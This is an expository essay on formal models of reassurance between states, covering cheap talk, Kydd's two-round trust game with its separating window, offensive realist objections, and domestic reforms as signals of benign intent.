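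Without talk, both sides would build in every meeting, so even the top row is a large improvement. But with talk, both sides keep the peace nine times in ten only if fewer than one country in a thousand is an expansionist, and this kind of equilibrium no longer exists once expansionists exceed 3.7 per cent of countries. More than four fifths of the insincere Doves in the top row aren't expansionists. They would rather keep the peace if they could be sure of their partner, but they build because they can't.

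No form of talk can expose the expansionists in this model. Baliga and Sjöström show that if talk prevents any arms races, expansionists must sometimes arm against peaceful opponents, since revealing themselves would only put the opponent on guard. They give Hitler's 1935 naval agreement with Britain as an example of a promise made by an insincere Dove.

Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, are more pessimistic about talk. In their model, the states are uncertain about the military situation they share. They face a prisoner's dilemma if technology favours the attacker and a stag hunt if it favours the defender. Each state has its own estimate of the situation, which may be slightly wrong.

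A state whose estimate clearly favours attack will defect. A state whose estimate favours attack slightly less thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that the other's estimate favours attack more than its own does. If it needs to be more than 50 per cent confident that the other will cooperate, it defects too. States whose estimates favour attack even less must then worry that this state will defect, and the same reasoning applies to every estimate. Every state therefore defects, even when both are certain that defence has the advantage and each is certain that the other knows it.

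Talk often fails to break the chain because of mimicry. Suppose an exchange of messages did lead some states to cooperate, and consider the one with the least favourable estimate. States with slightly worse estimates plan to defect but still want their opponents to cooperate, so they send whatever message achieves that. The least confident cooperator therefore hears the message from too many defectors to trust it. Acharya and Ramsay prove that talk fails in this way when only one state speaks and has a limited number of messages. When both speak and each has two messages, their proof covers states that need more than 7/8 confidence to cooperate. They have no general proof. They suspect that costly signals would often succeed where talk fails.

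The two papers differ in whether states want different things from talk. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, countries have different private costs, so some care more about certainty and others more about facing an unarmed opponent, and they choose different messages. The states in Acharya and Ramsay's model lack these differences, so they all want to say the same thing. Their model suits a crisis like that of 1914, which they contrast with the Second World War, when Germany wanted to overturn the existing order. Baliga and Sjöström's model is closer to the problem of recognising expansionists because its states are unsure of each other's preferences, but talk in it still doesn't stop any expansionist from posing as a Dove.

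### Why the greediest may not bother

Lying about its intentions takes a country no time, so even the most aggressive can do so. Earning trust through conduct usually takes longer, and in the meantime an expansionist must not take what it wants. Yoder reports that, across models of reassurance, the greediest states consistently pursue their aims at once, even if this provokes damaging opposition or prevents them from growing stronger.

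Suppose an expansionist wants territory worth V to it in each of the next two years. If it attacks now, it can hold half the territory for both years, but resistance reduces its payoff by 1, leaving V − 1. If it poses as a security seeker this year, it can take 80 per cent of the territory from an unprepared neighbour next year, for a payoff of 0.8V. Attacking now is better when V is above 5. A state with V = 3 gets 2.4 by waiting and 2 by attacking, so it would rather wait. A state with V = 10 gets 8 by waiting and 9 by attacking, because it would lose more from the delay than from resistance.

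In the example, fairly moderate expansionists are the most tempted to mimic. A state with V = 1 only breaks even by attacking, so it would sacrifice up to 0.8 to be trusted. A state with V = 3 would sacrifice only 0.4, and one with V = 5 would sacrifice nothing. The minimum separating cost here therefore depends on the moderate states. A receiver that assumes greedier states will sacrifice more for trust, and so demands enough to deter the greediest state it can imagine, may be asking for more than it needs.

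The result reverses if waiting brings much larger gains. If the expansionist were growing so quickly that waiting would give it 1.2V instead of 0.8V, it would wait no matter how greedy it was. Yoder argues that hostile rising powers often wait for this reason, behaving well while they are weak so that stronger states will let them grow.

Expansionists may also wait in order to surprise a rival. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2024) describes a state that is determined to fight for its demands but believes its rival doesn't know this. If the rival knew, it might give way, but it would probably prepare for war instead. The determined state may therefore imitate a less determined one to catch its rival unprepared.

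### Mimicry across generations

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov study reassurance in a long series of meetings between two groups. Each person lives for two periods. Each meeting pairs an old person from one group with a young person from the other, and the groups take turns supplying the old person. Members of bad groups are expansionists and always attack, while members of other groups are security seekers with stag-hunt preferences. A group's type never changes, and outsiders can't observe it. The prior probability that a group is bad is μ in the paper and 1 − t here.

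A young person sees whether the old opponent attacked, but misreads this with probability ε, and remembers only this observation in old age. An old security seeker who remembers an attack is alarmed and inclined to strike first. Before acting, the old person may send the young opponent a private reassuring message at a cost of k.

If the original stag-hunt payoffs are rescaled so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, the threshold is still 0.5. If an alarmed security seeker thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other group also consists of security seekers, a message that every security seeker believed would be worth 0.6 to it. It will therefore never give up more than 0.6 to send one.

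At lower costs, alarmed security seekers send the message some of the time, and expansionists copy it just often enough to keep the receiver's belief at 0.5. If t = 0.2 and 40 per cent of all old security seekers send the message, 10 per cent of expansionists copy them, so 100 potential senders produce eight sincere messages and eight false ones. Here too, receivers are more likely to cooperate when the message costs more. Half of the security-seeking receivers cooperate after a message that costs 0.15, two thirds after one that costs 0.3, and all of them after one that costs 0.6.

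When a message costs less than 0.15, fewer than half would cooperate, so an alarmed security seeker would attack even after sending its assurance. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's theorem includes messages in this range, but a receiver that expects both types to attack has no reason to cooperate. Messages can bring peace only when they cost between 0.15 and 0.6.

Fewer conflicts start within that band. Without messages, an alarmed security seeker always attacks. If 60 per cent of alarmed security seekers send a message that costs 0.3, and two thirds of the receivers respond, 40 per cent of meetings between an alarmed security seeker and another security seeker end peacefully.

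Gyarmathy and Lukyanov also conclude that conflicts, once started, last as long as before. Each attack alarms a young opponent, who attacks in old age and alarms the next, until someone mistakes an attack for peaceful conduct. On average this takes 1/ε periods, or ten if people misread one action in ten. But the proof assumes that conflicts start only where messages cost too little to work. In the intermediate band, an alarmed security seeker could send the same message during a conflict, with the same 40 per cent chance of peace, so some conflicts should end sooner.

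Two other steps in the argument are unsound. Security seekers with peaceful memories gain more from sending a message than alarmed ones do, because they are more confident that the other group will respond, yet the paper has them stay silent on the grounds that they gain less. The paper also sets the receivers' response so that alarmed security seekers break even, but it doesn't check that expansionists break even too, as they must if they copy the message only some of the time. The one-gesture model separately supports the claim that mimicry can hold belief at the threshold, but the predictions about who sends messages and how long conflicts last are less secure.

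Leaks change the long-run outcome. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov describe two equilibria that can exist when there is any chance, however small, that a message and what followed it become public. In the peace trap, a leaked message that leads to peace persuades both groups to cooperate forever. In the conflict trap, a leaked message that fails to prevent conflict leads both groups to attack forever. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore recommend private channels unless the public is likely to respond to one visible success by cooperating.

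The peace trap requires receivers to believe the first messages. By the logic of the one-gesture model, they will do so only if t is already at or above p* or if the message costs too much for expansionists to copy. Once a success is public, trust rests on solid evidence, because expansionists in this model always attack, so peace proves that both groups are security seekers. A public failure proves much less, because two frightened groups of security seekers can also produce one, and each then keeps attacking because it expects the other to attack. Outside the model, an expansionist might also fake a success by keeping the peace once in order to attack later on better terms.

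## Kydd's two-round model of trust under mutual suspicion

In the one-gesture model, one side has to prove itself and the other decides whether to believe it, and the sender loses the same amount by making the gesture whatever the receiver does. Rival states rarely fit this model. Each doubts the other, and the main danger of a conciliatory gesture is often that the other side will exploit it. Kydd modelled this situation in the 2000 article and developed the model in a 2005 book. Two agents interact twice, and the gesture is cooperating in the first round.

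A security seeker that cooperates in the first round loses if its partner defects and gains if its partner cooperates. This gesture is closer to a bet, and is neither a sunk cost nor tied hands, because its result depends on what the partner does at the same moment and not on what the sender does later.

### The two rounds

Each player knows its own type but not its partner's. Both begin with the same trust, t. In the first round, they choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each then sees what the other did, revises its trust and chooses again.

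The second round has the original payoffs, which range from 1 for a player's favourite outcome to 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by α, the stakes ratio. At α = 0.2, the first round might be a withdrawal from a minor border post and the second a settlement of the whole frontier. At α = 2, the first round matters twice as much as the second. The players don't choose α, but both know it.

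Take t = 0.4, at which security seekers defect in a single encounter, and α = 1. Now suppose that security seekers cooperate in the first round and expansionists defect, and that in the second round security seekers cooperate only if both sides cooperated in the first. Each type can then expect these payoffs, with the first round's given first:

| | Cooperates in round one | Defects in round one |
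|---|---|---|
| Security seeker | 0.40 + 0.60 = 1.00 | 0.47 + 0.33 = 0.80 |
| Expansionist | 0.27 + 0.60 = 0.87 | 0.60 + 0.33 = 0.93 |

A security seeker still loses about 0.07 on average by cooperating in the first round, but it now gains 0.27 in the second. An expansionist would gain the same 0.27 in the second round by mimicking, but it would give up 0.33 in the first, so it exploits its partner in the first round. Neither type would gain by changing its behaviour, so this is a separating equilibrium. Two security seekers who meet get 2 in total, compared with 2/3 if they had defected throughout.

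Expansionists also do better than they would if everyone always defected, with an average payoff of 0.93 instead of 0.67. In the one-gesture model, they gain nothing from a separating equilibrium. They gain in the two-round model because security seekers prove themselves by leaving themselves open to attack, and any expansionist they meet takes advantage of it.

### Deriving the window

An expansionist that cooperates in the first round gives up α/3 whatever its partner does. It gets 2/3 instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of 1/3 against a defector, in each case multiplied by α. In return, it gets to exploit its partner in the second round if the partner is a security seeker. That is worth 2/3 more than mutual defection and happens with probability t. The expansionist therefore declines to mimic if α/3 is at least 2t/3, or

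α ≥ 2t

A security seeker that cooperates in the first round also loses α/3 if its partner is an expansionist. But if its partner is a security seeker, it gains α/3, since it prefers mutual cooperation to exploitation. Its expected loss is (1 − t) × α/3 − t × α/3, which comes to α(1 − 2t)/3. The prize is mutual cooperation in the second round, which is again worth 2/3 more than mutual defection and again has probability t. The security seeker therefore takes the risk if α(1 − 2t)/3 is at most 2t/3, or

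α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t)

This upper limit applies only when t is below 1/2. At higher levels of trust, a security seeker would cooperate in the first round even if there were no second, so high stakes don't deter it. At t = 0.4, the separating window runs from 0.8 to 4.

These are the same two limits as in the one-gesture model, with the stakes ratio α as the size of the gesture. Trust is worth 2t/3 to both types, and each unit of α lowers an expansionist's payoff by 1/3 and a security seeker's by (1 − 2t)/3. The window in Kydd's model depends on the sender's initial trust in its partner, which determines both how likely the prize is and how likely the partner is to defect. In the one-gesture model, initial trust meant the receiver's trust in the sender, and it had no effect on the window.

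Yoder and Haynes explain why Kydd expected there always to be a window. Both types value their security, so both lose equally when a partner exploits them. Only expansionists also give something up by cooperating with a cooperator. They therefore always give up more by cooperating than security seekers do, so some stakes must be high enough to deter them but not security seekers. In the formulas, 1 − 2t is less than 1 whenever there is any trust, so the upper limit is higher than the lower one. Kydd concluded that security seekers can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

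### What happens outside the window

The model has three other equilibria, which correspond to the ways in which a first-round gesture can fail.

If trust is at least 1/2 and the stakes are below 2t, both types cooperate in the first round, which is called the cooperative pooling equilibrium. Neither side learns anything about the other's type, but security seekers already trust their partners enough to cooperate again in the second round, when expansionists exploit them. At t = 2/3 and α = 1, for example, an expansionist gives up 1/3 in the first round for an average gain of 4/9 in the second.

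Exposing expansionists takes higher first-round stakes when trust is high, because an expansionist can expect to gain more by waiting when its partner is more likely to be a security seeker. At t = 2/3, the first round would have to matter at least a third more than the second.

If trust is below 1/2 and the stakes are below 2t, the result is a semi-separating mixed equilibrium, in which expansionists sometimes copy the gesture and security seekers sometimes respond to it. Take 90 states, of which 30 are security seekers (t = 1/3), and let α be 0.6. In one equilibrium of this kind, all 30 security seekers cooperate in the first round and 24 of the 60 expansionists copy them. A state that cooperated is then a security seeker with probability 30/54, or about 56 per cent. When both sides have cooperated, security seekers cooperate again nine times in ten. A security seeker therefore has an even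 chance that its partner will cooperate again, which leaves it indifferent between cooperating and defecting. An expansionist is also indifferent to copying the gesture, because it loses 0.2 by doing so and has a 30 per cent chance of gaining 2/3.

In the one-gesture model, mimicry kept the receiver's trust at exactly 1/2. Trust must end up slightly higher here because a security seeker also has to allow for the 10% chance that another security seeker will be too afraid to cooperate.

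If trust is below 1/2 and the stakes are above 2t/(1 − 2t), both types defect in both rounds. In this competitive pooling equilibrium, cooperating would be strong evidence of good intentions, but security seekers find it too risky.

Yoder and Haynes, who later tested the model in a laboratory, list the equilibrium they expect at three levels of trust and six stakes ratios between 0.2 and 2. Each cell below gives the stakes ratios that lead to the equilibrium at the top of its column:

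| Trust (t) | Cooperative pooling | Mixed | Separating | Competitive pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | none | 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 1 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 | none | 1 and 2 | none |
| 2/3 | all from 0.2 to 1 | none | 2 | none |

The two limits derived above reproduce this table, apart from some ties. At t = 1/3, the window runs from 0.67 to 2, so α = 2 lies on the upper limit. A security seeker there does equally well by cooperating or defecting, and Yoder and Haynes assign the case to competitive pooling. At t = 1/2 and α = 1, expansionists are indifferent in the first round, and the table lists the case as separating. Cooperative pooling at t = 1/2 also depends on a tie, because security seekers that have learned nothing are exactly at their trust threshold in the second round.

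### Both sides have to move

Defecting in both rounds is an equilibrium at every level of trust and stakes, including inside the separating window. Kydd sets this equilibrium aside as unrealistic. Yoder and Haynes do the same, and add that first-round cooperation helps players coordinate, because two players who have both cooperated once can expect to cooperate again.

That helps only if both make the first move. Suppose trust is below 1/2 and everyone expects everyone else to defect. If one security seeker cooperates anyway, it may convince its partner that it is harmless, but it learns nothing about its partner, because both types were going to defect. Its own trust is still below the threshold, so it will defect in the second round. Its partner can foresee this and will defect too. In the one-gesture model, a security seeker could make the gesture alone because it had no reason to fear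 the receiver.

Unequal trust can also prevent any single value of α from separating the types on both sides. Suppose A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B is a security seeker, while B thinks the chance that A is one is 10 per cent. If A is an expansionist, it will mimic at any stakes below 0.6. If B is a security seeker, it will refuse to cooperate at any stakes above 0.25. With the payoffs used here, full separation would require an issue that mattered more to A than to B, such as one with a stakes ratio of 1 for A and 0.22 for B. Yoder and Haynes report that Kydd dropped the assumption of equal trust without changing the model's substantive results.

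### How the window narrows

*Overcoming Mistrust* (Kydd, 2000) uses a dilemma that can involve any number of players to formalise the common intuition that trust has to begin with small cooperative gestures. In the two-round model, too, the less the players trust each other, the smaller the first step has to be, but the range of suitable first steps shrinks much faster than the steps themselves.

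| Trust (t) | Lowest stakes that deter expansionists | Highest stakes security seekers accept | Share of the prize a security seeker gives up at the lowest stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 4 | 20% |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.111 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0204 | 98% |

At t = 1/3, the highest acceptable stakes are three times the lowest. At t = 0.1, they are only 25 per cent higher, and at t = 0.01 only 2 per cent higher. The last column gives the waste ratio, which is a security seeker's expected loss in the first round divided by its expected gain in the second. Here it equals 1 − 2t. At very low trust, a security seeker can still prove itself, but it gains almost nothing overall by doing so.

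The window narrows because the types differ only in what they want from a partner that cooperates. Against a partner that defects, both lose α/3 by cooperating. When the partner is almost certainly an expansionist, this shared loss is nearly all that either type sacrifices by making the gesture, so their sacrifices are almost equal. With these payoffs, as in the one-gesture model, an equal sacrifice could separate the types at only one size, and the window shrinks toward that size as trust falls to zero.

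Security seekers therefore need to know a lot to use the window. If the stakes are 0.22, the types separate only when trust is between about 9 and 11 per cent. Above that range expansionists will mimic, and below it security seekers will defect. Both sides must also agree on how important the first issue is compared with the second, and governments seldom measure such things to within a few per cent. A first step worth a fiftieth of the main issue may also go unnoticed. For example, scrapping a handful of missiles may look like a routine change to a rival's forces.

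Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that the window shrinks as trust falls, and say they would therefore not be surprised if reassurance succeeded less often in practice when trust is low. A suitable gesture exists at every level of trust in the table, as Kydd claims, but it becomes steadily harder to find as trust falls.

### The offensive realists' objection

Offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato deny that states can escape mistrust in this way. As Yoder and Haynes summarise their position, states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and have no higher authority to protect them, so they must act as if others were certain to be hostile, however unlikely that is. States may still cooperate when it suits them, but never out of real trust.

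In *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Rosato calls this view "intentions pessimism" and argues that great powers have difficulty getting the information that would justify confidence in each other. He applies the view even to relationships that supposedly rested on mutual trust, such as Germany's with Russia between 1871 and 1890 and Britain's with the United States around 1900.

The Goldilocks problem, which Yoder and Haynes trace to Rosato and Evan Montgomery, is the objection specific to reassuring gestures. Restraint makes a state less able to exploit others but also easier to exploit, so a gesture is either too dangerous to make or too safe to be convincing.

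Both of these failures occur in Kydd's model. The gesture is too dangerous in competitive pooling, and it involves too little sacrifice to be fully convincing in the mixed and cooperative pooling equilibria. Kydd replies that a separating window lies between these cases. The offensive realists are right that security seekers also lose something by showing restraint, but they overlook that expansionists lose more.

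Yoder and Haynes call this reply devastating to the logic of offensive realism. A rational state can't ignore good evidence, so if it sees a gesture that expansionists would not have made, it can't go on assuming the worst. Yoder and Haynes point out that Acharya and Ramsay's result, in which states defect even when both know that defence has the advantage, doesn't support the objection, because states in that model can only exchange costless messages. They allow that offensive realism might describe how people behave, even if it fails as a theory of rational states. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues continued the argument in *Correspondence* (2015), which responded to an article in which Rosato described the intentions of great powers as inscrutable.

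Kydd's reply refutes the claim that no gesture could be both safe enough and costly enough. It is less effective against the more modest objection that states will rarely find the right gesture when they need it most. If states typically start with trust of about 0.3, they have plenty of room for error. If rivals start at 0.05, they have to choose stakes within a range of about 11 per cent, and the objection is close to correct in practice. Whether the objection holds therefore depends on how much trust rivals have and how precisely they can judge it, neither of which the model can establish.

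Offensive realists begin with uncertainty about the other side's intentions, which implies only that t is less than 1. A state that literally assumed the worst would be certain that the other side was hostile (t = 0), and could not be reassured. The window disappears in that case because the state expects any cooperation to be wasted and so never tries it.

### When exploitation is more tempting

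Kydd's conclusion also depends on the payoffs. In the version used here, exploiting a trusting partner is worth as much to an expansionist as mutual cooperation is to a security seeker, so both types have the same amount to gain in the second round. The argument that expansionists always give up more than security seekers by cooperating leaves out these potential gains.

Suppose exploiting a partner is worth 4/3 to an expansionist instead of 1. Waiting until the second round to exploit is then worth t on average instead of 2t/3. The expansionist also loses a little more by mimicking, because it passes up a larger gain in the first round. Its total loss from cooperating is α(1 + t)/3, so it declines to mimic only if α ≥ 3t/(1 + t). The security seeker's limit doesn't change.

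At t = 1/3, the window runs from 0.75 to 2, only slightly smaller than before. At t = 1/8, the two limits meet at 1/3. At t = 0.1, expansionists will mimic at any stakes below 0.27 and security seekers will refuse any above 0.25, so no stakes separate them. The greater temptation hardly matters when trust is fairly high, but it closes the window when trust is low, because the two types then face almost the same cost.

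In this case, security seekers can be too mistrustful to reassure each other, whatever the stakes. This is compatible with Kydd's 2000 article, where he argues that reassurance will work if trustworthy actors are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. It is harder to reconcile with the unconditional claim in his later book. Yoder argues more broadly that the assumptions in existing models of reassurance make credible signals look more feasible than they are.

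### A minimum level of trust

More recent work seems to contradict Kydd directly. According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, political scientist Roseanne McManus and several coauthors argue that domestic policies are often better at building trust between rivals than foreign policy gestures such as arms reductions. They start from a two-round model, much like Kydd's, in which states can make only foreign policy gestures. In this model, trust can't grow unless it is already above a certain level. Below that level, both sides defect in both rounds because each fears the other and knows that the other fears it.

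The main reason for the difference is that the first round in the baseline model always matters as much as the second. Kydd takes the level of trust as given and asks which stakes would work, while McManus and coauthors take the stakes as given and ask how much trust is needed. With α = 1 and the payoffs used here, expansionists decline to mimic only if t is at most 1/2, and security seekers take the risk only if t is at least 1/4. Separation therefore requires trust between 1/4 and 1/2. The same calculation for other stakes gives these results:

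| Stakes ratio (α) | Least trust at which the types separate | Most trust at which the types separate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.05 |

Every row has a minimum level of trust that the states need to begin cooperating, and it falls towards zero as the stakes of the first issue fall. Two states with trust of 0.1 cannot begin if the only issue available is as important as the one they ultimately want to settle, but they could if they had an issue a fifth as important.

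However, the choice of stakes doesn't explain the whole difference. In McManus and coauthors' main numerical example, mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. Exploiting a partner is worth 1.5 to an expansionist and -0.1 to a security seeker, and being exploited is worth -0.9 to either. If both sides have equal trust and the two rounds matter equally, the types separate when trust is between about 0.30 and 0.47. Letting the states pick an issue of any size would lower the minimum only to about 0.17, because expansionists have more to gain from the second round than security seekers do. Rivals with less trust than that would need a gesture that proved as much while exposing them to less risk. Domestic reforms may sometimes provide one, because their benefits depend little on what a rival does.

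## When security seekers cannot afford the sacrifice

A security seeker can prove its intentions only if the smallest gesture that expansionists will not copy (B_g/c_g) is no larger than the largest one the security seeker is willing to make (B_s/c_s). In the running example, where B_s = 1, B_g = 1.5, c_s = 0.5 and c_g = 1, gestures from 1.5 to 2 meet both conditions. This range narrows if expansionists gain more from being trusted (B_g rises), if the gesture becomes a greater sacrifice for security seekers (c_s rises) or if it becomes a smaller one for expansionists (c_g falls).

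One of these changes alone would close the window only if B_g or c_s rose by more than a third, or c_g fell by more than a quarter. Smaller changes can close it together because their effects multiply. If B_g and c_s each rise by 10 per cent and c_g falls by 10 per cent, the smallest convincing gesture is 1.83 and the largest a security seeker would make is 1.82, so no gesture will work. Yoder describes several obstacles to reassurance that act on these three quantities, and many states face more than one at once.

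### Rising power makes patience pay

Receivers worry most about states whose power is growing, because these states will become more dangerous. A declining state has probably already shown what it wants, since it had the most freedom to act at its peak, and it becomes less dangerous every year. Receivers want to learn a rising state's intentions early, while they can still do something about them, but Yoder argues that this is when its good behaviour is least informative.

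Part of the reason is that a weak expansionist has little chance of taking what it wants, so it gives up little by not trying. This lowers c_g. It also has more to gain from being trusted, because a receiver that recognised its aims might stop its growth. This raises B_g.

Suppose a province is worth 2 to an expansionist, and attacking now would end its chances of taking the province later. If its power is stable, it might have a 60 per cent chance of success whether it attacks now or later. It gains nothing by waiting, because it gives up an expected 1.2 now for an expected 1.2 later. If its power is rising, it might have a 30 per cent chance now and a 90 per cent chance later. By waiting, it gives up an expected 0.6 for an expected 1.8, so it would sacrifice up to another 1.2 to keep the receiver from interfering.

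Growth also raises B_s, since a rising security seeker wants to avoid opposition that would hold back its economy. If growth doubled the value of trust to both types, the window would move from 1.5–2 to 3–4. A security seeker would have to make a larger gesture, but it would still gain by making one. The window closes only if growth raises the value of trust proportionally more for the expansionist. That seems likely when the expansionist can also use its new strength for conquest.

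Shifting power has the opposite effect in coercive bargaining, where states want to show that they will fight. A rising state that is willing to fight for an island today will be at least as willing when it is stronger. A rising state that is not yet willing to fight has good reason to back down and wait until it is stronger, so it seldom bluffs.

Restraint still has some value as evidence. Yoder notes that in formal models of shifting power, cooperative signals remain informative enough to keep states with compatible goals from fighting all-out preventive wars. When the shift in power is large, however, security seekers often cannot fully distinguish themselves from expansionists, and the remaining doubt leads to damaging conflict short of war.

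### Gestures that leave the sender exposed

Yoder points out that the military gestures Glaser, Kydd and others proposed can all leave a security seeker less safe. The threat may come from someone other than the receiver. For example, a state with two rivals may be unable to reassure one without becoming weaker against the other.

This danger raises c_s. It also raises c_g, because expansionists need protection too, but that doesn't cancel the effect. Suppose third parties are threatening enough that each unit of the gesture costs both types an extra 0.5, bringing their costs to 1 and 1.5. The smallest convincing gesture and the largest that a security seeker will make are then both 1. Any further danger would eliminate the range of gestures that are large enough to convince but small enough for a security seeker to make. If trust were worth the same to both types, the shared danger would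 narrow that range but never eliminate it.

Yoder argues that arms control and economic ties must favour the receiver to reveal anything, because an expansionist would happily sign an agreement that made it relatively stronger. On this view, an agreement that disarms both sides equally does not avoid the problem. A lopsided agreement is more convincing because it weakens the sender relative to the receiver, but that also makes it more dangerous for the sender. Verification adds a further risk, since inspectors who confirm that a state is complying may also learn where it is weak.

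Security seekers could sacrifice less by tying their hands, which means making a promise they would be punished for breaking, but someone has to impose the punishment. Voters may punish a leader who backs down from a threat, but hawkish voters have little reason to punish one who withdraws a concession to a rival. Kydd suggested that leaders could publicly embrace a pacifist ideology, so that any later aggression would lose them support at home. Yoder notes that this would also make it harder for them to act against hostile third parties.

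Allies could impose the penalty instead, since a state that breaks its word to a rival may break its word to them. For this to work, the sender must have allies it can't easily do without, and they must be able to leave. They must also disapprove of the betrayal, which is unlikely if they fear the same rival.

#### Montgomery's argument

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that the actions that demonstrate a state's motives will often make it more vulnerable to aggressors. Defensive realists, who believe that states can often reveal their intentions through their choice of forces, had looked for exceptions in military technology. They thought reassurance would be easiest when defensive weapons differ from offensive ones and defence has the advantage, because a state could then protect itself cheaply with weapons that threatened nobody.

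Montgomery replies that a defensive advantage doesn't make reassurance easier. It leads every state, whatever its aims, to buy defensive weapons, so a state has to make large concessions to show that its aims are good. A state can show its motives without endangering itself only when offensive and defensive weapons differ and neither attack nor defence has the advantage.

The window formula helps to explain why. Suppose the gesture consists of converting offensive forces into defensive ones, and trust is worth 1 and 1.5 to the two types as before. The costs below are invented, but they follow Montgomery's reasoning:

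| Military balance | Cost per unit to a security seeker | Cost per unit to an expansionist | Separating window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack has the advantage | 0.8 | 1.1 | none |
| Neither has the advantage | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.5 to 10 |
| Defence has the advantage | 0 | 0.1 | 15 upwards |

When attack has the advantage, a security seeker needs offensive weapons to protect itself, so c_s is high. When defence has the advantage, a state with only 10 units of offensive forces can't convert the 15 needed to deter mimicry, so it would also have to cut its defences, which would be dangerous.

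However, Montgomery sets a stricter standard than Kydd. A gesture can endanger the sender and still be worth making, as the smallest convincing gesture is in the running example. Montgomery gives good reasons to think that proving benign intentions usually carries some risk, but we would need a further argument to show that the risk outweighs the benefit of trust.

Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, concludes that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete for the means to security. Yoder is less pessimistic and thinks that reassurance is harder than signalling resolve but not practically impossible.

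### Paying for what others already provide

A state can also try to reassure others without changing its armed forces, by supporting international institutions that the receiver values. Joining them is weak evidence because membership brings benefits, and even a state that hopes to rewrite the rules may want a say in decisions. Helping to build and pay for the institutions is more convincing.

A security seeker, too, may be unwilling to make the sacrifice. An open trading system, for example, benefits even countries that contribute little to it. Yoder describes a state that sincerely prefers open trade but keeps its own tariffs high because a dominant power will let its exports in anyway. Contributing is a sacrifice compared with free-riding, even for a state that shares all the receiver's aims, so c_s is higher than those shared aims would suggest.

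Free-riding makes it hard to interpret a state that does nothing. Suppose that only 10 of 40 security seekers contribute, and none of 60 expansionists do. The receiver can trust the 10 contributors completely. Of the 90 states that do not contribute, 30 are security seekers, so its trust in them falls only from 0.4 to 0.33. It remains too wary to cooperate with any of them, and three quarters of the security seekers go unrecognised.

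Yoder expects rising states with compatible goals to contribute more as they grow and the older power can no longer pay for everything. The best evidence may therefore arrive late, because by the time a rising state has reason to support the institutions, the older power may have lost much of its ability to contain an expansionist.

### Gestures on the wrong issue

Kydd illustrated the two-round model with hypothetical states that sign a trade treaty first and a security treaty later. Yoder objects that a state can be harmless on trade and dangerous on security. A receiver therefore has to work out what the sender wants on each issue and how much the sender cares about it. Unless it knows how much the sender cares, it can't tell how much the sender gave up by cooperating.

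An expansionist can exploit this by making its gestures on issues that matter little to it, which lowers c_g. Suppose half of expansionists want to dominate trade and half want territory. For each unit of trade concession, the first group loses 1 and the second loses 0.5. A concession of 1.6 deters the first group, but the second loses only 0.8 by making it and gains 1.5 if the receiver trusts them. Deterring the second group would take a concession of 3, but a security seeker will give no more than 2.

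If t = 0.4, the receiver sees the concession of 1.6 from 40 security seekers and 30 expansionists. Its trust rises to 57 per cent, enough for it to cooperate. But those 30 expansionists all want territory. If the receiver cares most about territory, the gesture has failed to expose the states it most needed to identify.

Ambiguity also helps expansionists explain away hostile behaviour. Yoder lists four possible motives for China's claims in the South China Sea: natural resources, regional military power, control of maritime trade and national identity. The United States has much more reason to worry about some of these than others. An expansionist in this position can claim the least threatening motive, so it can take some of what it wants and still appear harmless. It then has to give up less to pose as a security seeker, which lowers c_g further.

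The same ambiguity can make a security seeker look hostile. A rising state may first quarrel over nearby matters that are vital to it but minor to the receiver. Once it gets its way on those, it may cooperate on everything the receiver values. Until then, the receiver can't be sure whether the quarrel is a local dispute or the start of a wider challenge.

### Reforms at home

A better gesture would require less sacrifice from security seekers without making mimicry correspondingly easier for expansionists. In *The Domestic Sources of International Trust*, Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2026) look for one in domestic politics. They change one feature of the first round to lower the minimum level of trust that foreign policy gestures require.

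The new feature is independence, a number β between 0 and 1 that measures how little a state's payoff from its choice depends on what the other state does. An arms cut has an independence close to 0, because its consequences depend heavily on whether the rival also disarms. Reforms to welfare, regulation or land use are close to 1. Immigration and press freedom fall in between, since a foreign power might, for example, use a freer press to spread propaganda. The second round remains an ordinary foreign policy encounter with an independence of 0.

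#### Why a large reform can be safe

In the article's main example, a security seeker gets 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, −0.1 for exploiting its partner and −0.9 when its partner exploits it. Suppose it is certain that its partner will defect in the first round. If its choice is fully dependent, it loses 0.9 by cooperating. If its choice is fully independent, it gains 1.1, because it wants the reform for its own sake and its partner can't spoil it. In between, what it gains or loses in the first round is

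1.1 × β − 0.9 × (1 − β)

This is zero when β is 0.45. Above that level, a security seeker will make the reform even if it is sure that its partner is an expansionist. The level equals the trust threshold p* for these payoffs, 0.9/(0.9 + 1.1). The two are equal because, in the first round, a choice that is 45 per cent independent is worth as much to a state that expects betrayal as a fully dependent choice is to a state that sees a 45 per cent chance of cooperation.

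Below the threshold, independence still reduces the trust that a security seeker needs. If the two rounds matter equally and both sides have the same trust and independence, the model gives these minimum levels:

| Independence of the first-round choice (β) | Least trust at which a security seeker will cooperate first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 |
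| 0.45 or more | almost 0 |

Part of the improvement comes from what each side expects of the other. A distrustful security seeker that faces an independent choice may cooperate anyway. Its partner can foresee this and so has less reason to defect out of fear.

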